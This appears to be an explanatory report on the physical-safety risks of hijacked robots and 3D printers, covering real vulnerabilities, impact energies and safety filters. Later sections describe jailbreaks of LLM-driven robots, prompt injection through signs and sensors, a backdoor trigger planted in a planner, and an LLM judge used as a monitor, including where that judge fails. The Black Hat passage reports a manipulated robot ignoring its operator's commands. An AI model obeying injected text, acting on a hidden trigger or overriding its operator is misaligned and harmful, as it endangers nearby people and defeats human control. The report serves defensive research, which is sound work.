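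The earlier example gave each of the six conditions an invented probability of 0.5, for a combined chance of 1.6%. If AI made entry, reach and control certain, the chance would rise eightfold, but only to 12.5%. If entry and reach were certain but control succeeded 31% of the time, as in PLCBench, it would be 3.9%. The true chance could be far lower for a machine with a good thermal fuse, or higher for one whose only protection is a firmware setting.

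PLCBench comes closest to measuring harm, because a run counted as a success only if the process stayed in a harmful state for a set time. But none of the tests required the timing an agent would need to hit someone with a robot. Attacking a heater is more like the PLCBench tasks, since the attacker would need to keep it too hot for long enough to do harm.

Researchers could measure some of this without endangering anyone by giving an agent control of a real printer or robot and leaving the machine's independent protection in place. They could use temperature sensors or a crash-test dummy to record how often the machine exceeds a safe limit. Buyers and regulators would learn more about the risk of injury from such a test than from another test on a simulated company network.

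## How easily are consumer robots taken over?

Security researchers have taken over popular robot vacuums, robot dogs and a humanoid, often because the robot or its maker's servers did not properly check who was sending commands. Finding such a flaw can take a specialist months, but using it can then be quick.

In nearly all known cases, researchers took control of the robots and reported what they had found. The best-documented exception is from 2024, when strangers drove Ecovacs robot vacuums around American homes and shouted at the residents.

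An attacker can reach a robot by short-range radio, over the home network or through the maker's cloud servers. The route largely determines how close the attacker has to be and how many robots one attack can affect. Researchers have found serious flaws on all three routes in robots from Unitree, a Chinese company known for relatively cheap robot dogs and humanoids.

### Nearby radio

A new robot needs the name and password of its owner's Wi-Fi network. Many robots accept these over Bluetooth from a phone app. If the robot does not check whose phone is sending them, a stranger within Bluetooth range can use the same connection. IOActive notes that an attacker 70 metres away could switch off the suction of the window-cleaning robot in the March 2026 AI study.

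In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw of this kind, which they called UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that it affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. All four models used the same built-in encryption keys to protect Bluetooth setup, so anyone with the keys could pose as the owner and get root access. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists the same four models and attributes the flaw to firmware they share.

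This was one of the flaws that researchers called wormable, because an infected robot could find and take over other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range. The attack they published only restarted the robot. Makris warned that a real attacker could also block firmware updates, which would keep a later fix from reaching infected robots.

Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that Alias Robotics found the same weakness when it tested the G1. This is useful confirmation, although the company's founder, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, was writing a paper with Makris and Finisterre at the time.

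The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May 2025. They got little response, and in July the company stopped replying, so the researchers published. Nine days later Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris said he had tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but that they had ignored him.

In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) described an investigation by the YouTuber Benn Jordan that again featured a way to run commands on a robot dog through its Wi-Fi setup. A robot is still vulnerable if its owner has not installed Unitree's fixes, so the investigation does not prove that the fixes failed.

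### UniBLEed

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published another Bluetooth attack, UniBLEed, after about three months of work on a Unitree G1. It gave him root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. By then, an attacker needed the target robot's own key, which suggests that Unitree had stopped using one key for all of them. But Unitree's servers gave the key for any G1 EDU to anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot.

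Accounts differ on which robots were at risk. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) says the attack worked on any G1 within Bluetooth range. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) limits the finding to the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model, and says nobody has confirmed that it applies to other models. The narrower description is probably safer to rely on because it matches the official advisory, VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, which lists only the EDU, with firmware up to version 1.5.2. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 but classes the attack as complex.

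Laflamme called this attack wormable too. He tested its spread only between two G1 robots in one room, where one infected the other. The test could not show how far an outbreak would go, or whether the attack works as well on a robot with different settings or a weaker signal.

Unitree responded much better than it had a year earlier. In July, before Laflamme published, it began checking ownership on its servers. An attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier, so the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it no longer works. The change protected every G1 EDU immediately, without owners having to install anything. It should also stop a worm from collecting a new key for each robot it reaches.

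The weaknesses in the robot itself took longer to fix. According to Modern Robotics, Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. Unitree also paid Laflamme a reward, which Paganini reports as $5,000 and Modern Robotics as $6,700. Either amount is small for three months of specialist work and far less than the robot's price of about $20,000.

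Laflamme had to combine several weaknesses in the robot and on Unitree's servers. Paganini correctly argues that this required no exotic tools, but few people could have done it. The attack is therefore better evidence that a determined expert can take over a humanoid than that anyone can.

### The home network

An attacker who is on the robot's Wi-Fi network, or who controls another device on it, may not need Bluetooth. Many devices trust everything on the home network, which is unsafe if a TV box on that network is infected by Kimwolf.

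CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27509*, a record from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, reports that some firmware versions of the Go2 robot dog accepted programs from any device on the same network without a login. The program ran with root access when someone pressed a particular button on the robot's controller, which the owner could do unknowingly during ordinary use. It stayed in place after a restart.

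The same mistake appears in more expensive machines. Modern Robotics reports that Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog for soldiers and security guards, let anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi steer it and watch through its cameras without a login. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-66411* (2026) describes a flaw in two of Ecovacs's professional cleaning robots, the DEEBOT PRO M1 and K1VAC, that may let an attacker connect to a robot and operate it without logging in. The flaw is rated only medium, at 5.3 out of 10, under a version of the standard scoring system that measures effects on data and on whether a device keeps working. It doesn't account for the robot's weight or whether people are nearby. A maker that repairs the highest-scoring flaws first could therefore put off fixing a flaw that lets strangers operate its robots.

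### The maker's servers

An attacker can reach robots in other countries through the maker's servers. In March 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that the company had not told owners about. Anyone with the service's key could find and take control of Go1 robots that were online. The researchers counted nearly 2,000 robots that had used the service, including some at American universities. Unitree called it a vulnerability rather than a backdoor, said hackers had obtained the key illegally, and shut the service down.

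Whether Unitree intended the access matters much less for judging the danger to owners than for judging the company. Once the key leaks, a service meant for customer support gives an intruder the same control as a deliberate backdoor.

A security flaw in DJI's Romo robot vacuums came to light in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, who owned one, used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted a digital token meant to prove that he owned it, but the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and view floor plans of strangers' homes. The Verge, which he told about the flaw, reported that he could also have driven the vacuums. DJI fixed the problem on its side that month.

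This is the clearest case so far of AI helping an outsider gain access to thousands of home robots, though Azdoufal meant no harm. The AI assistant appears to have saved him much of the work of studying an undocumented system. But he reached the other 7,000 vacuums because of a flaw in the servers, which an engineer without AI could also have found. The case therefore supports the idea that AI lets more people find such flaws, but it does not show that AI can get into a robot whose maker has done the basic checks.

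The Shark flaw may have exposed far more machines. Each vacuum had a digital certificate, a file that proved its identity to the servers Shark rents from Amazon. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the certificate from one vacuum also let him command others in the same region of Amazon's network. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought, using the certificate from one to control the other remotely. On models with a camera, he could also get live video, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

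In 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region. About 674,000 of the vacuums, or 45%, sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He did not take control of them, so this is an estimate of how many might have accepted commands. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw on its servers, and tokay0 recorded it as closed on 20 July 2026. Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

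The DJI and Shark flaws, and the server flaw in UniBLEed, came from nearly the same mistake. The servers checked that a request came from a genuine account or vacuum, but not that the sender was allowed to control that particular robot. This is like a hotel where any guest's key card opens every room. Encryption does not prevent this, because the request arrives through the proper channel with valid credentials.

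This sort of mistake also reduces the work needed to attack many robots. If an attacker using Bluetooth needed half an hour to travel to each robot (an invented figure), reaching 7,000 robots would take 3,500 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Through DJI's servers, reaching each additional robot took almost no work.

An attack through a maker's servers may reach the most robots, but it can give the attacker less control over each one than root access would. An attacker who sends the same commands as the app can usually do only what the app allows, such as driving the robot or turning on its camera, and any limits in the firmware still apply. With root access, an attacker may be able to remove those limits. Laflamme said that someone who had taken over a G1 could switch off its collision detection.

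### The Ecovacs hijackings

In October 2024, Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that strangers had taken over several Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in the United States within a few days that May. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard his vacuum making noises like a broken radio signal and saw in the app that someone was using its camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the vacuum, but it soon began moving again, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker in front of his family, including his 13-year-old son.

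In Los Angeles, another hijacked vacuum chased a family's dog while someone shouted through its speaker. In El Paso, someone used a third to direct racist slurs at its owner until he unplugged it.

Ecovacs said the intruder had used credential stuffing, which is trying usernames and passwords leaked from other websites in case people have reused them. A four-digit PIN was also supposed to protect the camera. But in December 2023, months before the hijackings, two security researchers had shown at a conference that an intruder could bypass it because only the app checked the PIN, not the server. Ecovacs said it had fixed this weakness and promised X2 owners a further security update in November 2024.

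If Ecovacs was right about the passwords, the hijackers needed much less skill than Laflamme or tokay0. They used the robots' remote control, camera and speaker as the maker had designed them to work. There is no sign that they used AI or installed malware, so the hijackings are evidence that some people want to take over consumer robots and can get into them, but not evidence about AI-enabled malware.

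The vacuum hijackings are some of the best evidence available about motive. Unlike botnet operators, these intruders gained nothing except the chance to frighten and insult people, and they made the vacuums move when silent spying would have been safer. A vacuum can do little damage, so we can't infer from the hijackings whether the same people would have been willing to injure someone with a stronger robot.

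The victims also found out only because the intruders wanted them to. Someone who watched quietly through the camera might never have been noticed. The small number of known hijackings is therefore better evidence that few people have used robots to harass strangers than that few people have broken into robots.

### Do makers fix the flaws?

Robot makers have a poor record of responding to researchers, though some have improved. When IOActive reported flaws to six manufacturers in 2017, four replied. Two of those four promised fixes that never came, and one flaw was fixed more than a year later. Unitree stayed silent over UniPwn in 2025 but cooperated over UniBLEed.

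The maker could fix the Shark flaw for hundreds of thousands of vacuums at once because the flaw was on its servers. A firmware flaw is harder to get rid of because every robot has to install the update, including those that have been switched off for a year.

A database of robot and AI flaws compiled by the Robotic Hacking Community and launched on 2 December 2026 has 255 robot records. Only 127 of them (49.8%) have a confirmed fix, and 81 (31.8%) carry a warning of serious effects on physical safety. The group found that an attacker could use 167 of the flaws (65.5%) over a network without a login or any action by the user.

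The group is less independent of the security industry than its name implies. According to a description on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions, the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne sells products for finding weaknesses in robots and protecting them, so it benefits if robots look insecure. The figures may still be right, and other researchers can check them because the database is open. The 81 safety records need the most checking, since they depend on the group's judgement about what a robot might do.

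### What a count of flaws does not measure

It is tempting to combine these percentages into a single measure of danger, but the published totals don't allow it. There are 128 robot flaws without a confirmed fix. The number that are both unfixed and open to attack without a login is at least

167 + 128 − 255 = 40,

and at most 128. Depending on the overlap, it is therefore between 16% and 50% of the robot records. The number that also threaten physical safety could be anywhere from 0 to 81. A buyer would most like to know this last number, and anyone with the individual records could count it.

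Even then, the count would not measure how many robots are at risk, because a flaw in a prototype with ten users and a flaw in a vacuum with a million users each count as one record. A fix may also exist without confirmed evidence of it. For example, Unitree reportedly released the UniBLEed firmware update, but the person who found the flaws has not tested it.

Researchers also choose which robots to examine. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A brand may therefore have many recorded flaws because more people looked for them, or none because nobody has tested its robots.

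Many flaws never enter the official records. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) presented an earlier attempt at a database for robot flaws, because they thought existing databases covered robots badly. In a forum discussion of the project, *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, its supporters complained that many robot flaws do not reach the CVE list, and that CVE entries give little information about a flaw's impact or how to fix it. The March 2026 AI study alone found 38 flaws for which the researchers requested no CVEs. If the new database lacks all 38, adding them would increase its robot records by 15%.

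Flaws in a maker's servers often get no CVE, partly because the maker can fix them without owners having to install anything. A count based on public records may therefore leave out some of the flaws that exposed the most robots.

AI can also fill the records with flaws that do not exist. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security firm JFrog checked 55 CVEs from a single online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. They had still reached the US government's database. These were not robot flaws, but there are only 255 robot records, so a batch of that size would make up about a fifth of the total.

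## Could a hijacked robot injure someone?

A hijacked humanoid, robot dog, lawnmower or industrial arm could injure someone badly, while a robot vacuum could do little more than trip them. Researchers have switched off the safety settings of industrial arms and made a compromised humanoid hit a mannequin. Nobody has publicly documented a hijacked robot injuring a person.

The hackers who drove Ecovacs robot vacuums around American homes could frighten people but could do little to injure them, because the vacuums are light and slow. How much more harm a stronger robot could do depends partly on physical factors such as its weight and speed.

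### How hard can a robot hit?

A robot of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has ½*mv*² of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass drops by a height *h*, it gains another *mgh*, where *g* is 9.8 m/s². The masses and speeds below are close to those that makers publish for common models, such as Unitree's G1 humanoid and Go2 robot dog, but the two heights are assumptions.

| Machine | Mass | Motion | Energy |
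|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | about 0.2 joules |
| Humanoid, walking | 35 kg | 2 m/s | about 70 joules |
| Robot dog, running | 15 kg | 3.5 m/s | about 90 joules |
| Window-cleaning robot, falling | 1 kg | drops 10 m | about 100 joules |
| Humanoid, falling | 35 kg | centre of mass drops 0.6 m | about 200 joules |

A 7 kg bowling ball dropped from 1 metre lands with about 70 joules. The vacuum has roughly a four-hundredth of that.

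The most useful comparison comes from factories, where some robot arms work beside people without a cage. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for contact between these arms and people in the specification ISO/TS 15066, and in 2025 it moved them into ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. The limits, which draw on tests with 100 healthy adults, are set roughly where contact starts to hurt, not where bones break. ISO wrote them for workplaces, so they don't account for children or frail people.

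For a brief blow to the chest, the limit is a force *F* of 280 newtons. The specification treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness *k* of 25,000 newtons per metre, so the energy limit is

*E* = *F*²/(2*k*) = 280²/(2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules.

For a hand or lower leg it is about 0.5 joules. A vacuum that bumps into someone's ankle stays below this.

The walking humanoid is far above the chest limit, even though a person would not absorb all of its energy. When a robot of mass *m*₁ hits a part of the body with an effective mass of *m*₂, the energy that goes into the impact is

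½ × *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) × *v*².

The specification treats the chest as a 40 kg mass, which gives a collision energy of about 37 joules, more than 20 times the limit. The humanoid would have to slow down to about 0.4 m/s to meet the limit. This calculation treats the robot as a single rigid body, and real joints would give a little. But the specification allows no moving contact with the head, and a 1.3-metre humanoid is about the right height to hit a child's head.

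### Injuries that take little energy

These limits are for blunt contact, so they don't help assess the danger of a lawnmower's blades, which can cut someone at very low energies. They are also less useful for an arm that traps a hand against a table, because the motor keeps pushing after the first contact. In 2022 a chess-playing robot in Moscow broke a seven-year-old boy's finger this way, without any hacker involved.

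Most attacks on a robot can injure someone only if a person is in the wrong place, but an exoskeleton in use is always strapped to its wearer's legs. The motor commands that researchers found in the Hypershell exoskeleton's wireless connection are therefore more worrying than you would expect from the device's modest power.

A vacuum could trip someone by stopping at the top of a staircase or behind their heels. The energy of the impact would come from the person's own fall. A 70 kg person whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres hits the floor with about 480 joules, more than twice the energy of the falling humanoid. An attacker would need luck or a good view through the camera to cause such a fall, but an older person could break a hip.

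A robot with hands can also harm people using objects. Contaminating a drink takes no more force than serving one, so a robot that meets every contact limit could still poison somebody. Very few home robots can do chores like serving drinks today, but the makers of home humanoids are trying to sell robots that can.

Strong robots can kill people. A US government researcher counted 41 deaths involving robots in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In most cases, a large, fixed industrial robot struck the victim while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. As far as anyone knows, these deaths were all accidents. Humanoids are too new, and too rare in homes, to have a comparable record.

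### Between a command and a movement

Whether an attacker can use a robot's strength depends on the safeguards between a command and the motors. An advanced robot may have four layers of safeguards, though many consumer robots lack one or more.

The planner turns a request into steps. DeGeurin explains that if someone asks a kitchen robot to cut up an apple, a language model breaks the request into actions such as finding the apple, putting it on a board and picking up a knife. The controller then turns each action into joint positions and speeds, many times a second.

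A software safety filter sits between the controller and the motors and usually passes commands on unchanged. If a command would bring an arm too close to an obstacle, the filter replaces it with the most similar command that meets its safety rule. The last safeguard is a hard-wired stop, which cuts power to the motors whatever the software does.

Someone who misleads the planner still has to get past the controller, the filter and the hard-wired stop. Malware with root access may be able to override the planner, controller and filter together if they run on computers the attacker controls. In that case, only the hard-wired stop is sure to work, and somebody has to be close enough to press it.

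Even in factories, software has been replacing hard-wired protection. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues warned about this in 2017 in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. They also surveyed people who worked with industrial robots. Of the 20 people who answered, 60% said they had needed to customise the default safety measures. The sample is small, but it suggests that safety settings have to be adjustable for ordinary reasons, which may also let intruders change them.

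#### Why switching off a humanoid is dangerous

A humanoid robot falls over when it loses power, whereas a wheeled vacuum stops and most industrial arms have brakes that lock. Most of a humanoid's weight sits high above two small feet, so its motors must constantly correct its balance, and without power its joints go limp.

If its centre of mass drops 0.6 metres, the fall takes at least

√(2*h*/*g*) = √(2 × 0.6/9.8) ≈ 0.35 seconds,

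and the robot lands at about 3.4 m/s, faster than it walks. A person beside it has little time to move. Pressing the stop button on a 35 kg humanoid that is attacking someone could therefore drop it on them, with nearly three times the energy it had when walking.

It would be safer for the robot to crouch or sit down before switching off, but that requires power and working software. An attacker who controls the software may be able to prevent it. A maker can reduce this problem by running the stopping routine on a separate computer that the rest of the robot cannot reprogram, or by building a lighter robot.

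### Hijacked arms and a mannequin

In 2017, IOActive disabled the safety features of an industrial arm made by Universal Robots, a Danish company. IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* describes the attack, which worked on three of the company's models. Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* reports that an update in May 2017, about four months after IOActive told the company about the flaws, did not fix them. Rethink Robotics, another robot maker, appeared to have fixed its own flaws by then.

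The security firm IOActive told Bloomberg that the arms could fracture a skull even at low speeds, according to Engadget (2017), but this claim did not come from an impact test. These arms are safe to stand next to largely because their software keeps them slow and makes them stop on contact. Energy rises with the square of speed, so an intruder who doubles an arm's speed limit can quadruple the energy of a blow.

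Two years later, researchers at the robot security firm Alias Robotics wrote malware that removed this protection. *Industrial robot ransomware* (Mayoral-Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) presented Akerbeltz, a prototype that took over a UR3, one of Universal Robots' smaller arms. It locked the control screen behind a ransom message, encrypted the owner's programs and disabled the default safety configuration. The researchers did not release the code.

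Akerbeltz is good evidence that one piece of malware can both lock a robot and switch off its protection, but much weaker evidence that malware could injure someone. The researchers mentioned that a version could be written to damage the robot or hurt people, but they did not try it. People wrote Akerbeltz without AI, and its target was an industrial robot. Because it was a proof of concept, it never had to spread or make money.

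The greater danger from robot ransomware may be an accident after the robot returns to work. An extortionist doesn't need to disable the safety settings, since a locked robot already costs its owner money. But if the malware did disable them, and the owner paid or restored the programs and restarted the arm, staff would be standing next to a robot that no longer stops when it touches them. Universal Robots told its customers to treat a robot as a new system, with a new risk assessment, after any change to its safety settings, but a factory rushing to restart production might not know that the settings had changed.

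The demonstration closest to an attack on a person is described in *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a secondhand account by the investment firm Activant Capital. According to it, security researchers took control of a Unitree G1 humanoid's motors at a conference in Shanghai in late 2025, and the robot hit a mannequin over the head on a spoken command. The attack also reportedly spread to other robots nearby.

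If the account is right, researchers have already hacked a popular humanoid robot and made it hit a mannequin. The account doesn't include a measurement of the force. As a rough guide, an arm with 2 kg of moving mass that swings at 3 m/s (invented figures) carries 9 joules, nearly six times the limit for a blow to the chest. But a person, unlike a mannequin, would probably step back after the first strange movement.

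### Defeating a safety filter

Malware with root access might switch off a humanoid's safety filter. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether someone could defeat the filter without breaking into the robot. In the attack it studies, an ordinary user gives the robot an extra errand. For example, a hospital visitor asks for a glass of water while the robot is delivering medicine.

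Each task is harmless on its own. But the errand can leave an arm in a posture or at a speed that prevents the filter from keeping the rest of the original task safe. The filters in the study check only the next instant, so they can let the robot move into a state it can't safely get out of.

The trouble comes from a setting that determines how strongly the filter steers away from an obstacle. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to choose. An arm is moving at 1 m/s when the filter reacts, with 10 cm to spare. If the arm slows down at a rate of *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop:

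- At 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 cm and hits the obstacle.
- At 8 m/s², it needs about 6 cm and stops in time.
- If the filter requires 20 m/s² but the motors can manage only 10 in that posture, no command satisfies the filter, and the robot may freeze or collide.

A safe setting therefore can't be too weak or too strong. Bao and colleagues saw the same pattern in one of their simulated attacks, which stopped working as they raised the setting and then started working again. The safe range was narrow, and it changes with the task, the obstacle and the position of the arm, so a maker can't find one value that is always right.

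Researchers tested seven types of filter and found a working attack against each in simulation. They then picked one attack per filter at random and repeated it on a real Unitree G1 robot, where all seven filters failed again. Only the robot's upper body moved, because testing the whole body would have risked wrecking an expensive machine. The single obstacle stayed still, and no person took part.

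The paper also describes a tool that automatically searches for harmful errands. It found 3,277, compared with 1,760 from random guessing with the same number of attempts. That is 1.86 times as many, although the figure in the paper's summary is three times.

The more troubling result is that about 35% of the random guesses made the robot fail in situations where it would have finished the original task safely. The researchers chose situations they knew were vulnerable, so this is not the failure rate in a typical home, which nobody knows. But if random errands can defeat the filter this often in a vulnerable situation, a family could do it by accident.

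The method is difficult for an attacker to use. The study assumes that the attacker knows the filter's exact settings, the position of the obstacles and the robot's current task. A moving person is also harder to plan for than a fixed obstacle. An attacker who wanted to hurt a robot's owner would probably find it easier to look for a way to bypass the filter.

If an intruder can do only what the robot's app allows, people's safety depends on the limits in the robot's software. Bao and colleagues found that these limits can fail even when nobody has tampered with them. A filter is still much better than nothing, but it should not count as independent protection. They suggest that a robot refuse new errands until it has finished its scheduled tasks, which would make a humanoid less convenient. They also point out that an ordinary emergency stop is not a complete solution, because it may make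 the robot fall.

### Misleading the model that directs the robot

If a robot's planner is a language model, an attacker may be able to mislead it with words or pictures instead of installing malware.

The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes RoboPAIR, an early automated method for jailbreaking robots, from 2024. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. RoboPAIR succeeded against all three systems its creators tested: a driving model, a wheeled robot and a Unitree Go2 robot dog. They had full access to the driving model's code but could only exchange messages with the Go2's model, so keeping a model's code secret was not enough to protect it. However, the tests used 2024 models, and an attack counted as successful if the model agreed to a harmful task, even if no robot hurt anyone.

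Since then, researchers have found that the attacker doesn't have to be the robot's user. In a UC Santa Cruz study (2026), misleading text on signs, posters or other objects could change an AI-directed machine's decisions because the model treated the text as an instruction.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 did something similar to a Go2. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the team used Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models and influenced the robot only through its ordinary camera and microphone. Nearby speech and things the robot saw could make it behave more aggressively. In some cases, it ignored or delayed its operator's later commands.

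The Russian headline says that the robot dog attacked a person, but the article reports no injury. It also gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether the attack works nearly every time or only occasionally. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested attacks through a robot's sensors more systematically, running each version 100 times on five models. A stage demonstration can prove that an attack is possible, but buyers and makers need repeated trials to know how likely it is to succeed.

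The Black Hat work weakens one earlier reason for thinking injuries would be hard to cause, which is that an attacker who controls an ordinary robot's motors still has to work out where the victim is. A robot with a capable AI model can recognise people and walk up to them by itself, because its owner wants it to. Someone who misleads the model, or malware that takes control of it, could use this ability without having to build it. A running 15 kg robot dog has enough energy to knock over a child or an older person.

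However, an attacker who uses sound or pictures usually has to present them within range of each robot's microphone or camera. That is possible in a shop or a street but difficult in thousands of private homes at once. An attacker close enough to do this could often hurt the victim more easily without a robot, though using one might make it harder to prove who was responsible.

### A hidden trigger and its defence

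A backdoor in the model avoids some of these difficulties. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a study from Binghamton University in New York, planted one by tampering with a small set of learned settings that adapts the main language model to household tasks, without changing the model itself. The robot behaved normally until a request contained a secret word, and then its planner produced a harmful plan.

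Researchers tested this attack on seven models. When a request contained a secret word, the planner wrote the complete harmful plan 97% to 100% of the time. Without the word, it behaved as it should in at least 99.4% of cases. It also did about as well at ordinary tasks in a simulated house as it had before the attack, so an owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

These percentages refer to written plans, not injuries. Even without tampering, the planners completed only 37% to 69% of ordinary tasks in the simulated house on average, depending on the model, so a harmful plan could easily fail too. The researchers also ran a plan on a real robot arm, which brought a toy knife down on a toy hand, but a person could have pulled their hand away. All seven models were small or old by the standards of 2026, and nobody has reported whether the attack works as well on larger ones.

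The attacker also needs access before the robot goes into service, either to the training data or to the place where a company adapts the model. That access would be hard for a stranger to get, but not for a dishonest supplier. The owner could do everything right and still have a compromised machine, as with the XCPE TV boxes, whose manufacturer had built in the malware. Someone would also have to say or send the secret word. In tests with ten secret words, other words put in the same place set off the harmful plan in 2.5% of cases, so a backdoor might occasionally be triggered by accident.

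*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, describes a defence in which another language model judges the robot's plan and can stop it if it is harmful. The judge checks the plan one step at a time and records what each step has changed, because every step can look innocent by itself. For example, pouring a cleaning product into a cup is not obviously an attack until the robot uses the cup to serve coffee.

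To test PROTEA, the researchers inserted harmful actions into copies of 750 harmless household plans. They compared it with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. With that method, the best of six models caught 95.5% of the harmful plans and the worst caught 50.7%. PROTEA helped the three weakest models catch substantially more. With the other three, it mostly added false alarms. When Grok-3-mini was the judge, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 93% to 69%, and it caught slightly fewer harmful plans.

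False alarms are a bigger problem at home than in this test, because nearly every plan in a real home is harmless. If half the plans in the test were harmful, Grok-3-mini wrongly stopped about 7% of the harmless ones with the simpler method and 43% with PROTEA. At those rates, a robot that makes 20 plans a day would raise one or two false alarms a day with the simpler method and eight or nine with PROTEA. Few owners would put up with eight or nine a day for long before switching the defence off.

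Newer models would probably make better judges than the ones in this test. The judges tested were worst at noticing that a robot was throwing away something important, such as keys or a wallet, but they detected fire hazards and poisoning fairly reliably. The researchers wrote the harmful actions themselves instead of using plans from their backdoored models, so the test doesn't show how well PROTEA would stop their own attack.

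A judge like this also checks only what passes through the planner, so it cannot catch malware that sends commands straight to the controller.

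## What harm can a compromised 3D printer do?

A compromised 3D printer could start a fire, produce a part that breaks in use, or damage itself. The evidence is strongest for damage to the printer, because a fault in one manufacturer's cloud service damaged customers' printers in 2023. Researchers have crashed a drone by sabotaging a printed propeller. Nobody has publicly documented an attacker starting a fire or injuring someone through a 3D printer.

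An ordinary desktop printer is dangerous mainly because it stays hot for hours while its owner is asleep or at work, and because people sometimes rely on the things it makes. It can't move around, and its motors can do little worse than pinch a finger. It also has no AI model for an attacker to mislead.

### How a design becomes an object

A print begins with a design file that describes the shape of an object. A program called a slicer divides the shape into thin horizontal layers and writes a list of instructions, such as where to move the nozzle, how much plastic to push out and how hot to make it. Most desktop printers use a family of instructions called G-code. The printer's firmware reads the instructions in order and operates the motors and heaters.

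A 3D printer's instructions, called G-code, can reach it on a memory card, through a cable, over the local network or through the manufacturer's cloud service. Rossel, Mladenov and colleagues, in *Security Implications of Malicious G-Codes in 3D Printing*, note that no secure protocol for sending them is in wide use. They examined 593 G-code commands and judged that an attacker could misuse 278 of them (47%) to spy on prints, spoil them or disable the printer. They tested attacks on eight devices. Someone who used a shared printer once could steal or spoil the next person's work.

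The figure of 278 includes commands that only reveal information, so it is not a count of ways to hurt someone. Manufacturers can't remove every command that an attacker could misuse, because a printer has to accept instructions to move and heat up.

An attacker who alters a design file affects only the objects printed from it. Altering the printer's firmware gives much more control. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) warns that an attacker who does this can operate the motors and heat source directly or lock the owner out. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) describes an experiment in which a printer with altered firmware made a pyramid when instructed to print a cube.

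### The drone that fell

A printed part with a hidden weakness is more dangerous than one that is obviously wrong, such as a pyramid in place of a cube. The fullest demonstration is *dr0wned* (Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2016), in which the researchers played both the attacker and the victim, a hobbyist who prints replacement propellers for a drone. They broke into the victim's computer, copied the propeller's design file and replaced the original with a weaker version. The printed propeller looked normal from the outside.

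The researchers first tested the propellers indoors, with the drone taped to a table. A propeller printed from the original file ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for over five minutes, while a sabotaged one broke after about 10 seconds, at 10,457 rpm. For the flight, they fitted one sabotaged propeller and three good ones. The drone climbed rapidly several times, and after 1 minute and 43 seconds the sabotaged propeller broke and the drone fell. The crash destroyed the camera and a motor and cracked the casing. Lynn (2016), in *Researchers Hack 3D Printer to Sabotage a Drone*, values the drone at $1,000, though the researchers' own paper puts it at about $500.

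Nobody was hurt in the experiment, but a similar crash could injure someone. A drone of this type weighs about 1.2 kg. In a hypothetical fall from 30 metres, it would gain about 350 joules, minus losses to air resistance, which is more than a falling humanoid robot would gain.

The experiment proves that an attacker can destroy a drone by hacking the computer that holds the design for one of its parts, but the researchers controlled almost everything that a real attacker would have to leave to chance. They knew which part the victim would print and what it was for. They owned the same printer and drone, so they could test altered designs until one failed the way they wanted. The victim's computer was missing an available security fix, and the victim opened the file they sent. They also chose the flight manoeuvres that put the most stress on the propeller.

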